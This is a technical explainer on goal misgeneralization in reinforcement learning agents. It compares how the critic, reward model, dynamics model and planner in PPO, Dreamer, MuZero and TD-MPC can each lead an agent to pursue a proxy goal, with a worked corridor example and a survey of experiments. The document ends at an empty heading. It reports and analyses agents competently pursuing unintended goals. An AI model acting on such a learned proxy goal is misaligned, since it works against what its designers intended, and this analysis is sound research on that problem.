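# Evidence on goal misgeneralization in model-based and actor-critic reinforcement learning agents

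## What goal misgeneralization is, and the parts of a reinforcement learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward comes from reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way to the right end, but it usually ran past the coin.

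Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent behaves competently under new conditions, but its behaviour serves a goal other than the one it was rewarded for, even though the training reward was correct. In CoinRun, the intended goal is to reach the coin, and reaching the right-hand end of the level is a proxy goal. The same behaviour achieved both goals throughout training, but not under the distribution shift, which is the difference between the training and test situations.

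The CoinRun agent mapped images to actions without a model of its world. Other agents, such as those in the Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC families, also learn to predict the effects of their actions. They have more learned parts, so a wrong goal can come from more places, and tracing it requires knowing what each part does and when the agent uses it.

### Capability failures and badly written rewards

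A capability failure is incompetent behaviour under new conditions: the agent gets stuck, dies or moves about to no effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both capability failure and goal misgeneralization. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and in training it could find the order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When it was paired with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it showed goal misgeneralization. It followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its own past reward. This also left it with less reward than the capability failure, since an agent that stands still or moves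 at random in this task usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

A badly written reward (reward misspecification) is a separate fault, which can be distinguished from goal misgeneralization by the agent's score. If the CoinRun designers had mistakenly rewarded touching the wall, an agent that ran to the wall would score perfectly, and the designers would be to blame. In goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues point out, the agent scores poorly on the same reward that trained it. Agents with a world model require one more distinction, because they learn their own predictor of the reward. If the game rewards reaching the coin but the learned predictor outputs a high number at the wall, the training reward was still correct. The error arose in learning, so it counts as a possible source of goal misgeneralization and not as misspecification.

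### A definition and two preconditions

Langosco and colleagues make "pursuing a goal" precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's recorded path through the test environment. Either the agent is pursuing some reward, or it is following an unoptimized policy, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation assigns the path a probability, averaged over many candidate rewards or many candidate rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its paths, the reward-pursuing explanation gives the higher probability.

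Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using hand-constructed paths. For a walker that always headed to the old goal position, the negative logarithm of the probability (smaller means a better explanation) was 14.1 under the reward-pursuing explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule one. For a walker that knew only one memorized route and moved at random when off it, the corresponding figures were 72 and 69, so the definition rightly classed it as a capability failure. A walker that reached the true goal wherever it lay also came out as reward-pursuing, so the definition must also require low reward. The check covers only clear cases. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the averages the definition uses for a game as large as CoinRun, so there they name a plausible proxy goal and show that the behaviour fits it.

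Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the test situation, which they provisionally take to mean that a little further tuning would produce the intended behaviour. If a test level puts the coin on a platform that the agent has never learned to climb, its run to the wall looks purposeful, but Shah and colleagues would call the result a capability failure. They state that their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally. Both definitions are based only on behaviour, so neither can be used to identify which part of an agent is at fault.

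Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, because an agent that sees only a few levels tends to memorize action sequences that fail in new levels. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training and stop correlating with it later. Both are necessary, since an agent that did well in training must have pursued something that correlated with reward there. They are not sufficient, because the agent may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on what is easiest to learn with the given network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect the favoured proxies to involve simpler features than the intended goal or to be rewarded more often. Neither condition depends on the type of agent. In the same CoinRun levels, a world model would also learn from data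 in which the coin and the wall appear together.

### The parts of an agent

The reward is the number the environment returns after each step. In CoinRun, it is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Agents discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, just below 1, for each step of delay. Langosco and colleagues used γ = 0.999, which makes a coin 100 steps away worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.0. At γ = 0.997, the value in recent versions of Dreamer, the same coin is worth about 7.4.

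The policy, or actor, is a learned function that maps a situation to action probabilities. Before a gap, it might give "jump" a probability of 0.9. The critic, or value function, predicts the discounted future reward from a situation. If the agent reliably takes that coin in 100 steps, a correct critic outputs 9.0. The correct output depends on the agent's policy, so it is 0 for an agent that will run past the coin. Both functions usually take their input from an encoder, a network that compresses raw observations into an internal state. In Atari games, MuZero's encoder turns the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions into one such state.

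A world model adds two more learned functions to the encoder. The dynamics model predicts the next internal state from the present one and an action: from "standing before the gap" and "jump" it should predict "standing beyond the gap". The reward model predicts the immediate reward, 10 for the step that touches the coin and 0 for the step before it. (Dreamer also learns to predict whether the episode continues, which in CoinRun would mean predicting that the level ends at the coin.)

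Some agents also use a planner, which compares imagined action sequences before the agent moves. For example, it might find that "right, right, right" ends in the gap while "right, jump, right" ends beyond it, and choose the second. The planning horizon is the number of steps the planner imagines before relying on the critic's estimate. A policy prior is a policy that steers the planner towards certain actions first.

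The terms "actor-critic" and "model-based" can be confusing because they describe different properties of an agent, and one agent can have both. An actor-critic agent trains a policy with the help of a learned value function, while a model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts its environment. PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agent, is an actor-critic method without a world model. Dreamer is an actor-critic agent that trains inside its world model. PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, had no actor and planned online with its world model.

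"Planning" is ambiguous too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies all four versions of Dreamer as "background planning", which means that imagined experience trains the policy, not that the agent looks ahead before each move. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, make the same distinction between models that improve learning and models that improve acting, and note that one agent can do both. MuZero does both. In what follows, only a procedure that runs before each action counts as a planner.

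### How four agents train and choose an action

PPO (proximal policy optimization) has the fewest parts. In each round of training, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out, the current policy plays in several copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps. The critic then helps to estimate each action's advantage, that is, how much better things went than expected. The building block is the one-step surprise

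$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where r is the real reward and V the critic's output. Say the agent leaps over a saw, earns nothing, and the critic's output rises from 8.0 to 8.5. With γ = 0.999 the surprise is 0 + 8.49 − 8.0, or about 0.49. PPO adds up the surprises of the following steps with shrinking weights, raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It also removes the incentive for big changes: with the usual setting, once an action with positive advantage has become 1.2 times as probable as under the old policy, the training objective offers nothing for a further increase. Meanwhile the critic learns to reduce its squared prediction error. A current textbook, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), still gives this pair of a clipped objective for the actor and a loss for the critic.

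A PPO agent chooses actions by sampling from its policy, without using the critic, so deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour. The code documentation in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes a "step" function that returns an action along with the critic's estimate, and an "act" function that returns only the action. During training, the critic can still affect what the actor learns, through the advantages and through a shared encoder. Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared one image network, so training the critic helped shape the features that the actor uses. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks in their simulated robotics experiments.

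Dreamer moves this training into imagination. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, describe three operations that repeat throughout the agent's life. It fits its world model to stored experience. Then, starting from states in that experience, it imagines short sequences in which the actor picks the actions, the dynamics model supplies the next states and the reward model supplies the rewards; actor and critic learn from these. Finally it acts in the real environment and stores what happens. The training target for each imagined state, in the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

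$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right).$$

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, z is the imagined state, and λ (often 0.95) sets how much weight the target gives to the rest of the imagined sequence relative to the critic's immediate estimate. At the end of the sequence, the target uses only the critic's estimate. In the third version of Dreamer, imagined sequences are 16 steps long. If the coin is 100 steps away, a correct reward model predicts zero reward at all 16 steps, so the actor's entire signal comes from the critic. The critic learns the coin's value from sequences that start close to the coin, and repeated updates spread that value back to earlier states.

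The way the critic trains the actor has changed between versions of Dreamer. The first Dreamer updated the actor using gradients of the predicted values, backpropagated through the dynamics model, so the updates depended on how the critic's output changes with the imagined state. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), instead raises the probability of actions whose imagined return exceeds the critic's estimate, much as PPO does with real returns. Its critic is also trained partly on replayed real rewards, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for imagined ones. In DreamerV2, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their errors cannot alter its representations, unlike in a PPO agent with a shared encoder.

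DreamerV3 chooses actions by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning", and it doesn't use the critic or the reward model at that point. The actor's input combines the encoded image with a recurrent memory, which is updated by a network in the world model. Part of the dynamics model therefore runs at every step, although it doesn't simulate future steps.

The same holds for the fourth version, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). Its policy takes its input from the same transformer (a type of large neural network) that predicts the next frames. Training changed more. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict recorded video of the game Minecraft, then learns a reward model and a policy that imitates the recorded players. Only then does it improve that policy by reinforcement learning in imagination, with a penalty for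 straying from the imitated behaviour. It never acts in the real game during training. The players' habits are another possible source of a wrong goal, because the policy starts from them and the penalty keeps it close to them.

MuZero, by contrast, consults nearly everything it has learned before every move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it an encoder, a dynamics function that outputs both the next hidden state and the reward, and a prediction function that outputs a policy prior and a value. To choose an action, MuZero encodes the present situation and grows a tree of imagined continuations. Each pass, called a simulation, walks down the tree and at every node takes the action with the highest score

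$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Q is the average return of the imagined paths that have included the action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N counts visits, P is the policy prior's probability, and c is about 1.25. When the search reaches an action it has not yet tried from that node, the dynamics function predicts the next state and reward, and the prediction function gives the new node a value and a prior. The search then adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end and updates Q for each action on the path. After 50 simulations in Atari games, or 800 in board games, MuZero samples its real move according to how often the search visited each action at the root. A setting can make it favor the most visited action more strongly.

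The policy prior strongly affects which actions the search tries. Suppose a node has 49 visits, none of which tried a particular action. If the prior gives that action a probability of 0.01, its score is 1.25 × 0.01 × 7, or about 0.09, and the search will pass it over as long as another action scores higher. With a prior of 0.5, the score would be about 4.4, high enough for the search to select the action immediately. An accurate reward model is of little use for an action that the search never expands. Planning can also add little to the prior. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the prior.

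MuZero trains by replaying stretches of real experience. It runs the dynamics function forward along the real actions for five steps and compares three outputs with targets at each step. The reward should match the observed reward. The value should match the real rewards of the following steps plus the search's estimate after them, or the final result in board games. The prior should match the search's visit counts, so the policy learns to imitate the planner. The loss requires the hidden state to support these three predictions, but not to resemble the true state of the game (the idea behind "value equivalence"). Later variants keep this design. MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on old experience to get fresh targets, and He et al. report that an improved search by Danihelka et al. plays Go strongly with as few as two or four simulations.

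TD-MPC also plans before each action, but without a tree. Hansen, Su and Wang introduced it in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. It samples several hundred short action sequences, adds some that its learned policy proposes, and scores each by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat{r}_t + \gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H),$$

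the predicted rewards over the planning horizon H plus the critic's estimate at the end. (Here Q is the critic itself, which takes a state and an action as input.) The planner keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them and repeats this a few times. Then the agent carries out only the first action and plans again from the next observation.

The horizon is short: five steps in the original and three in its successor, TD-MPC2. If the nearest reward is 100 steps away, a correct reward model would predict zero total reward for every candidate sequence, so only the critic's estimate would rank them. The agent trains on replayed real experience. The dynamics model learns to predict the encoder's output for the next observation, the reward model learns to predict the observed rewards, and the critic learns to match each reward plus its own discounted estimate one step later. The policy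 learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values, so an error in the critic can affect behaviour through both the final term of the score and the sequences that the policy proposes.

These differences determine what researchers can learn from component replacement at test time. Component replacement means exchanging one learned part for an exact or corrected version while leaving the others unchanged. Replacing the critic can change the next action of a trained MuZero or TD-MPC agent, but not that of a trained PPO or Dreamer agent, even if the actor learned its wrong goal from a faulty critic. To see any effect in PPO or Dreamer, a researcher would have to correct the critic during training. In the table, "acting" marks a part that the agent uses to choose actions, and "training only" marks a part that affects behaviour only through what other parts learned from it.

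| Agent | Encoder | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Dynamics model | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | acting | acting | training only | none | none | none |
| Dreamer | acting | acting | training only | training only | imagines futures in training only; supplies memory or features when acting | none |
| MuZero | acting | acting, as policy prior | acting, at the end of each imagined path | acting | acting | acting: tree search |
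| TD-MPC | acting | acting, proposes some sequences | acting, at the end of the horizon | acting | acting | acting: repeated sampling of short sequences |

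## Theory: how a wrong goal can enter through each part

A planner such as TD-MPC's scores an imagined action sequence by adding the predicted rewards of its H steps to the critic's estimate of the last state's value, each discounted for its delay. An error in any learned part can affect which sequence the planner chooses. The encoder supplies the first internal state and the dynamics model supplies the later ones, so a mistake in either gives the reward model and the critic the wrong input. The policy influences which sequences the planner considers, though it isn't a term in the score.

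Hansen and colleagues describe different roles for the two terms of this sum. When a simulated humanoid runs, planning with the model can produce accurate joint movements, while the critic's long-term estimates guide the direction of running. If the roles are split this way, an agent with a wrong critic could keep its skills but go to the wrong place.

### What the training data leave open

The reward model learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the observed reward. Suppose one function outputs 10 when the agent touches the coin, and another outputs 10 when the agent reaches the wall. If the coin is next to the wall in every training level, both functions have zero error. So do any weighted average of the two and a function that requires both coin and wall. Training on more levels of the same kind would not change this. If the coin is then moved away from the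 wall, the first function outputs 10 at the coin, the second outputs 0, and an average weighted 70 to 30 towards the first outputs 7.

The critic can also learn the wrong goal. Distance to the coin and distance to the wall are equal in every training state, so a value estimate based on either one fits equally well. This can happen even if the reward model is correct, because the critic still learns only from states where the two distances are equal. Dreamer's critic learns mostly from predicted rewards and can pick up the reward model's mistakes, while the critics of MuZero and TD-MPC learn from replayed real rewards and can go wrong independently of the reward model.

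Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Some reward functions differ only in scale, so no behaviour could distinguish them. Others would lead to different behaviour, but only in situations the observer never saw. Goal misgeneralization can arise from this second kind of ambiguity.

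### A corridor with a moved coin

An example shows what each part contributes. A corridor has cells 0 to 10, with an end wall at cell 10. In training, the coin was always at cell 10. In the test, the coin is at cell 2 and the agent starts at cell 4. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The critic has learned to estimate value from the distance to the wall. At d steps from the wall, it outputs 10 × 0.9^(d−1), which was correct everywhere in training. For now, the encoder, dynamics model and reward model are all correct, and the planner considers every action sequence.

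With H = 1, a step right leads to cell 5, where the critic outputs 6.56, for a score of 5.90 after one discount. A step left leads to cell 3, where the critic outputs 5.31, for a score of 4.78. Neither step reaches the coin, so the reward model contributes zero to both scores and its accuracy makes no difference. The agent goes right, and the same comparison favors going right at every later step until it reaches the wall.

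With H = 2, two steps left reach the coin. The second step pays 10, discounted once, so the score is 9.00, with nothing added afterwards because the episode is over. Two steps right still score 5.90. The agent now takes the coin, although its critic is exactly as wrong as before. (A planner that overlooked the end of the episode would add another 3.87 to the left-hand score and make the same choice.)

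In this corridor, the planner goes to any coin within its horizon of H steps, because reaching the coin scores at least 10 × 0.9^(H−1), whereas a critic that never outputs more than 10 can add at most 10 × 0.9^H. If the coin is beyond the horizon, the critic's values determine which way the planner moves. For example, if the coin were at cell 1, three steps away, a two-step planner would move away from it.

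The reward model can make the same mistake as the critic, predicting reward at the wall and none at the coin. Two steps left then score 0, because they earn no predicted reward and the episode ends there. Two steps right score 5.90, so the agent goes right. (A planner that ignored the end of the episode would add the critic's 3.87 to the left-hand sequence, which would still score less than 5.90.) A longer horizon no longer helps. With H = 6, the planner's simulated path reaches the wall, where the reward model falsely predicts a reward of 10, and the score for going right is again 5.90.

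When only the reward model is wrong, the critic still correctly values closeness to the coin. With H = 1, the agent first steps left to cell 3, which scores 9.00, compared with 7.29 for stepping right. From cell 3, stepping onto the coin scores 0, because the reward model assigns it no reward and the episode then ends. Stepping back to cell 4 scores 8.10. The agent therefore moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4, which is a capability failure. This reward model would lead the agent to the wall only if the planning horizon reached that far. With H = 6, going right scores at least 5.90, and the best alternative scores 4.78.

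### How much the horizon can correct

Theorists have studied the same trade-off as a question of lost reward. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a bound on how far a planning agent's return J can fall below the best possible return J*:

$$J^*-J\le\frac{2C+\epsilon_p+2\gamma^H\epsilon_v}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

C is proportional to the dynamics model's largest error and is zero when that model is exact. ε_p is how far the planner's chosen sequence scores below the best one, and ε_v is the critic's largest error. At a discount of 0.9, the bound multiplies the critic's error by 18 for H = 1, by about 8.5 for H = 2 and by about 2.9 for H = 5. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on TD-MPC-type planners, restates the bound.

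Sikchi and colleagues assume the reward function is known. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, also allow the predicted reward to be off by up to α at each step. This adds a term of 2α/(1−γ) to their bound, which is 20α at a discount of 0.9 and does not depend on the horizon. Likewise, looking further ahead in the corridor corrected the error in the critic but not the error in the reward model.

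The bounds are of limited use for goal misgeneralization, though, because they assume the worst case over all states. In the corridor the critic is off by 5.70 at cell 1, so for H = 1 the bound allows a loss of more than 100, even though the agent can lose at most 10. The bounds also measure only lost reward, so an agent stuck in a corner and an agent that runs skilfully to the wrong end can count as equally bad.

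A remedy for one kind of error can strengthen the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues worry about faulty dynamics, such as a simplified physical model that leads a robot to over-correct its pushes until the object leaves the surface. Their method, MPQ(λ), therefore uses the critic's estimate at every imagined step and not just the last. It averages the scores for all horizons from 0 to H, with λ setting the weight of the longer ones. Applied to the corridor with H = 2 and λ = 0.5, the average for going left is

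$$0.5\times4.78+0.25\times3.87+0.25\times9.00\approx5.61.$$

Going right scores 5.90 at all three horizons, so the agent runs to the wall again, even though its reward model and dynamics model are both exact. With λ = 0.95 it would take the coin. Relying less on the dynamics model means relying more on the critic, which does harm when the critic's values reflect the wrong goal.

### Can a better dynamics model make things worse?

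Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that improving an agent's transition model could increase goal misgeneralization if its reward model is systematically biased. They consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model (the dynamics model) and judges the imagined paths with a learned reward model. A better transition model would probably reduce capability failures, but with a biased reward model the agent would also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. They conclude that measures which usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful in this case.

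The argument holds if the corridor has a pit at cell 7 and both the reward model and the critic favour the wall. An agent whose dynamics model fails to predict the pit walks into it and dies, which is a capability failure. An agent with a better dynamics model jumps the pit and reaches the wall, which is goal misgeneralization. The type of failure changes, but the reward is zero in both cases. The better model would lead to lower reward only if the wrong destination gave negative reward, as in Shah and colleagues' sphere task, where skilfully following the wrong partner brought repeated penalties.

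The argument holds only if the reward model's bias persists as the states it receives become more accurate, which isn't guaranteed. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) discusses errors on "hallucinated" states, which a dynamics model generates in imagined sequences. A reward model may be wrong on these states even if it is accurate on real ones. In that case, a better dynamics model would remove the cause of the false rewards, and the agent's apparent goal could improve along with its competence.

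The argument also doesn't apply to every agent with a world model. Ngo and colleagues illustrate their idea of a goal with PlaNet, which has no critic, so the goal has to come entirely from the reward model. If an agent has a critic and the critic is the biased part, a better dynamics model makes a longer planning horizon practical, and in the first corridor a horizon of two steps was enough to recover the coin. Hansen and colleagues link horizon to model accuracy in practice. They start training with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually, because early plans would otherwise mostly reflect the model's errors. If the dynamics model itself introduces the wrong goal, improving it addresses the problem directly.

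A better world model can also expose a biased reward model, if the agent keeps learning. An agent that jumps the pit reaches the wall with a predicted reward of 10, receives 0, and so gets a training example that distinguishes the wall from the coin. An agent that dies in the pit never gets that example. Ngo and colleagues assume that training and deployment are separate and that the agent doesn't learn during deployment, so under their assumption the reward model is never corrected. They offer the argument as an intuition and report no experiment on it. They also say it is unclear which representations PlaNet's policies learned. The argument is sound as a conditional claim about biased reward models, but it gives no reason to expect that better world models worsen goal misgeneralization in general.

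### Value equivalence: how a dynamics model can carry the proxy

Up to this point a bad dynamics model was merely inaccurate. It can also contain the proxy goal, especially when training requires it only to support predictions of reward and value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this way of training a formal basis. In their terms, a model consists of a reward function r and transition probabilities p. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, they consider the one-step update

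$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right],$$

the expected reward of the next action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. The predicted next states themselves need not match.

Fewer models remain equivalent as the sets of policies and functions grow. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the space of equivalent transition models has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. If only the agent's cell counts as the state, the corridor has 11 states and 2 actions. Two independent policies and eleven independent functions then reduce the bound to zero, which leaves only the true model. A single policy that always goes right leaves the effects of "left" open, no matter how many functions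 are added.

A model can predict every training reward and value in the corridor without error even if it doesn't represent the coin. For example, its internal state could be a single number, d, the agent's distance to the wall. A step right subtracts 1 from d, and a step left adds 1. The reward model outputs 10 when the agent reaches the wall, and the critic outputs 10 × 0.9^(d−1). In the test, the encoder outputs 6, just as it would if the coin were still at the wall. At H = 2, the planner computes 5.90 for right and 3.87 for left.

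No single part of that model is clearly at fault. The encoder left the coin out, but no training target required it to include the coin, and the other parts are correct functions of its output. Component replacement is also difficult. A researcher can't simply insert the exact reward function, because it needs the coin's position, which the internal state doesn't contain.

Strict value equivalence applies to every state, so it rules out a model that omits the coin if levels with a moved coin count as states. In practice, agents minimize a loss over only the transitions they have sampled. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the appeal of value-equivalent models as their ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. In the corridor, the coin is the whole task, but the wall made it redundant in training, so omitting it did not increase the loss, just as omitting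 an irrelevant feature would not.

There are good reasons to accept this risk. Grimm and colleagues trained models on data from a policy that acted randomly in small navigation, ball-catching and pole-balancing tasks. Value-equivalent models led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state, particularly when the model had little capacity. But they tested the policies in the same environments that supplied the data, so the results don't show what happens when a previously redundant feature becomes important.

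MuZero fits the scheme only loosely. By Grimm and colleagues' classification, its training covers more policies and functions than the related methods they list, which should leave fewer wrong models. But its action sequences come from the agent's own policy, which soon goes right nearly all the time in the training corridor. Jinke He and colleagues note that planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if equivalence holds for every deterministic policy. They expected MuZero's model to be less accurate for policies it had not executed, and their measurements supported this. TD-MPC is also trained to predict the encoder's next output, which keeps imagined states consistent with encoded ones but can't restore an object that the encoder omits.

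Early versions of Dreamer learn to predict observations, so their internal state must hold enough information to reconstruct the coin. This helps keep the model from dropping features that varied in training, even those with no effect on reward, such as a decorative object, but it helps less with features that never varied independently. A network trained only on scenes where the coin is beside the wall may reconstruct a coin wherever it predicts a wall.

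Suppose the encoder correctly reports the coin at cell 2, but after one imagined step the dynamics model places it at cell 10, where it was in every training transition. The reward function is exact, and the critic correctly values closeness to the coin. Two imagined steps left take the agent to cell 2, eight steps from the imagined coin, for a score of 3.87. Two steps right take it to a cell four steps from the imagined coin, for a score of 5.90. The agent therefore runs to the wall, where its dynamics model predicts the coin will be.

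### Hard-coding the reward

Because a learned reward model can be wrong, a designer might hard-code the reward instead. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture of this kind, which minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. The cost has two parts. A hard-wired "intrinsic cost" measures immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent drift towards bad behaviour.

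In the corridor, the intrinsic cost would be −10 at the coin, wherever the coin lies. That rules out a reward model that has learned to reward reaching the wall, and a two-step planner would find the coin. But with a horizon of one step, the choice of action still depends on the critic. In LeCun's simplest scheme, training retrieves a past state and a later intrinsic cost from memory, then reduces the squared difference between the critic's output for that state and that cost. If those memories come from levels with the coin at the wall, the critic can learn distance to the wall as easily as before. A summary from LeCun's employer, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists the precise training of the critic among the details still to be defined.

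Some of the critic's influence is intentional. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the proposal, explains that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. If an agent is meant to learn some of its drives, its designers can't fix all of them in advance.

The hard-wired intrinsic cost also depends on learned modules. Its input is a state that the perception module estimates or the world model predicts, so a fixed rule about coins gives the wrong result if the world model wrongly predicts that the coin is at the wall. Another module, the configurator, weights the terms of the intrinsic cost for each task, so their balance can change even though the terms themselves are fixed. LeCun also leaves open how to train the configurator. He suggests training a fast policy to imitate the planner's choices, so that the agent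 can act without planning. If that policy copied a short-sighted planner's habit of moving right, it could keep the habit even after someone corrected the critic.

### Different faults, the same behaviour

A wrong policy can produce the failure by itself. In the training corridor, "always go right" earned full reward. An agent that has learned this rule and acts without planning, as PPO and Dreamer do, walks to the wall even if its critic and any reward or dynamics model it has are exact. In an agent that plans, the same policy can still bias the search toward the wall as a prior, though less in TD-MPC than in MuZero, because TD-MPC also samples action sequences at random.

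The table collects the variants of the corridor without the pit. In each row, all the parts not named are correct.

| Faulty part | How the agent chooses | Score for right | Score for left | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | planner, H = 1 | 5.90 | 4.78 | runs to the wall |
| Critic | planner, H = 2 | 5.90 | 9.00 | takes the coin |
| Reward model | planner, H = 1 | 7.29 | 9.00 | hovers beside the coin |
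| Critic and reward model | planner, H = 2 | 5.90 | 0 | runs to the wall |
| Dynamics model | planner, H = 2 | 5.90 | 3.87 | runs to the wall |
| Policy | no planner | none | none | runs to the wall |

Someone who watches only the agents' movements can identify the hovering agent but cannot tell apart the four that run to the wall. All four count as goal misgeneralization by the behavioural definitions. The planner's scores do not always distinguish them either. At H = 2, the model that leaves out the coin and the dynamics model that places it at the wall both lead to scores of 5.90 for right and 3.87 for left. Lengthening the horizon helps in the case where only the critic is wrong, because it brings the coin back within reach. To separate the others, a researcher has to look inside the agent or swap its parts one at a time.

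## Direct tests of goal misgeneralization, and what actor and critic each learned

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. published the best-known tests of goal misgeneralization in 2022. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) began as an attempt to reproduce one of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) varied how often training separates the intended goal from the proxy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined agents that learn one goal after another. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study in which the policy is a decision tree.

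None of these agents had a learned world model. Most used PPO, but Shah and colleagues mainly used V-MPO, which also trains a policy alongside a value function.

| Task, and what differs at test | Source | Training algorithm | Learned world model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: coin at random places, not at the right-hand end | Langosco and colleagues | PPO | none | runs to the end, usually past the coin |
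| CoinRun, replication | Shah and colleagues | V-MPO | none | same |
| Maze: cheese at random places, not in the upper right corner | Langosco and colleagues | PPO | none | goes to the corner |
| Maze: yellow gem and red line in place of a yellow line | Langosco and colleagues | PPO | none | usually goes to the gem |
| Keys and Chests: keys outnumber chests, not the reverse | Langosco and colleagues | PPO | none | collects keys it doesn't need |
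| Monster Gridworld: episodes of 200 steps, not 25 | Shah and colleagues | V-MPO | none | keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone |
| Tree Gridworld: trees become scarce as the agent improves | Shah and colleagues | V-MPO | none | fells nearly all trees before it learns restraint |
| Coloured spheres: partner visits them in a wrong order | Shah and colleagues | reinforcement learning, plus a side task of predicting the partner's position | none | follows the partner |
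| Three grid worlds: proxy and intended goal separate | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | PPO | none | pursues the proxy if training rarely separated the two |
| Mazes with two coloured objects | Brown and Young | PPO | none | goals from earlier training persist |
| Grid with lava: goal and lava in new places | *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* | decision-tree policy | none | gets stuck |

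The last row is a capability failure, although the case study presents it as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also give examples without reinforcement learning. They prompted a language model with ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns each, in which the correct first step was to request the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still generated a question about what 6 was.

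No comparable test of a Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC agent appears to have been published by October 2026. Some recent work comes close, including *AnyGoal* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for world models in which familiar states and actions occur in new combinations because the behaviour serves a new goal. A diverse set of models had difficulty predicting what would happen. One danger the paper identifies is that a model can predict well by relying on regularities in the recorded behaviour. For example, if the player in the training data always runs right, a model can predict the next image fairly well without learning what "left" does. Such a model could mislead a planner, but the benchmark only scores predictions and doesn't test which goal an agent would pursue with them.

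*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studies a Dreamer-type agent that learns several tasks in turn. When the agent forgets an earlier task, the paper traces the failure to the actor and finds that the world model retains what it learned. This is evidence that the parts of one agent can fail separately, but forgetting a task is a loss of competence, not goal misgeneralization. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planning agents that propose intermediate targets, some of which are impossible to reach. It argues that an estimator that rejects these targets reduces both goal misgeneralization and capability failures. However, an impossible target differs from a proxy goal, which can be easy to reach, like the wall in CoinRun, and the work wasn't designed to separate the two.

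### CoinRun in detail

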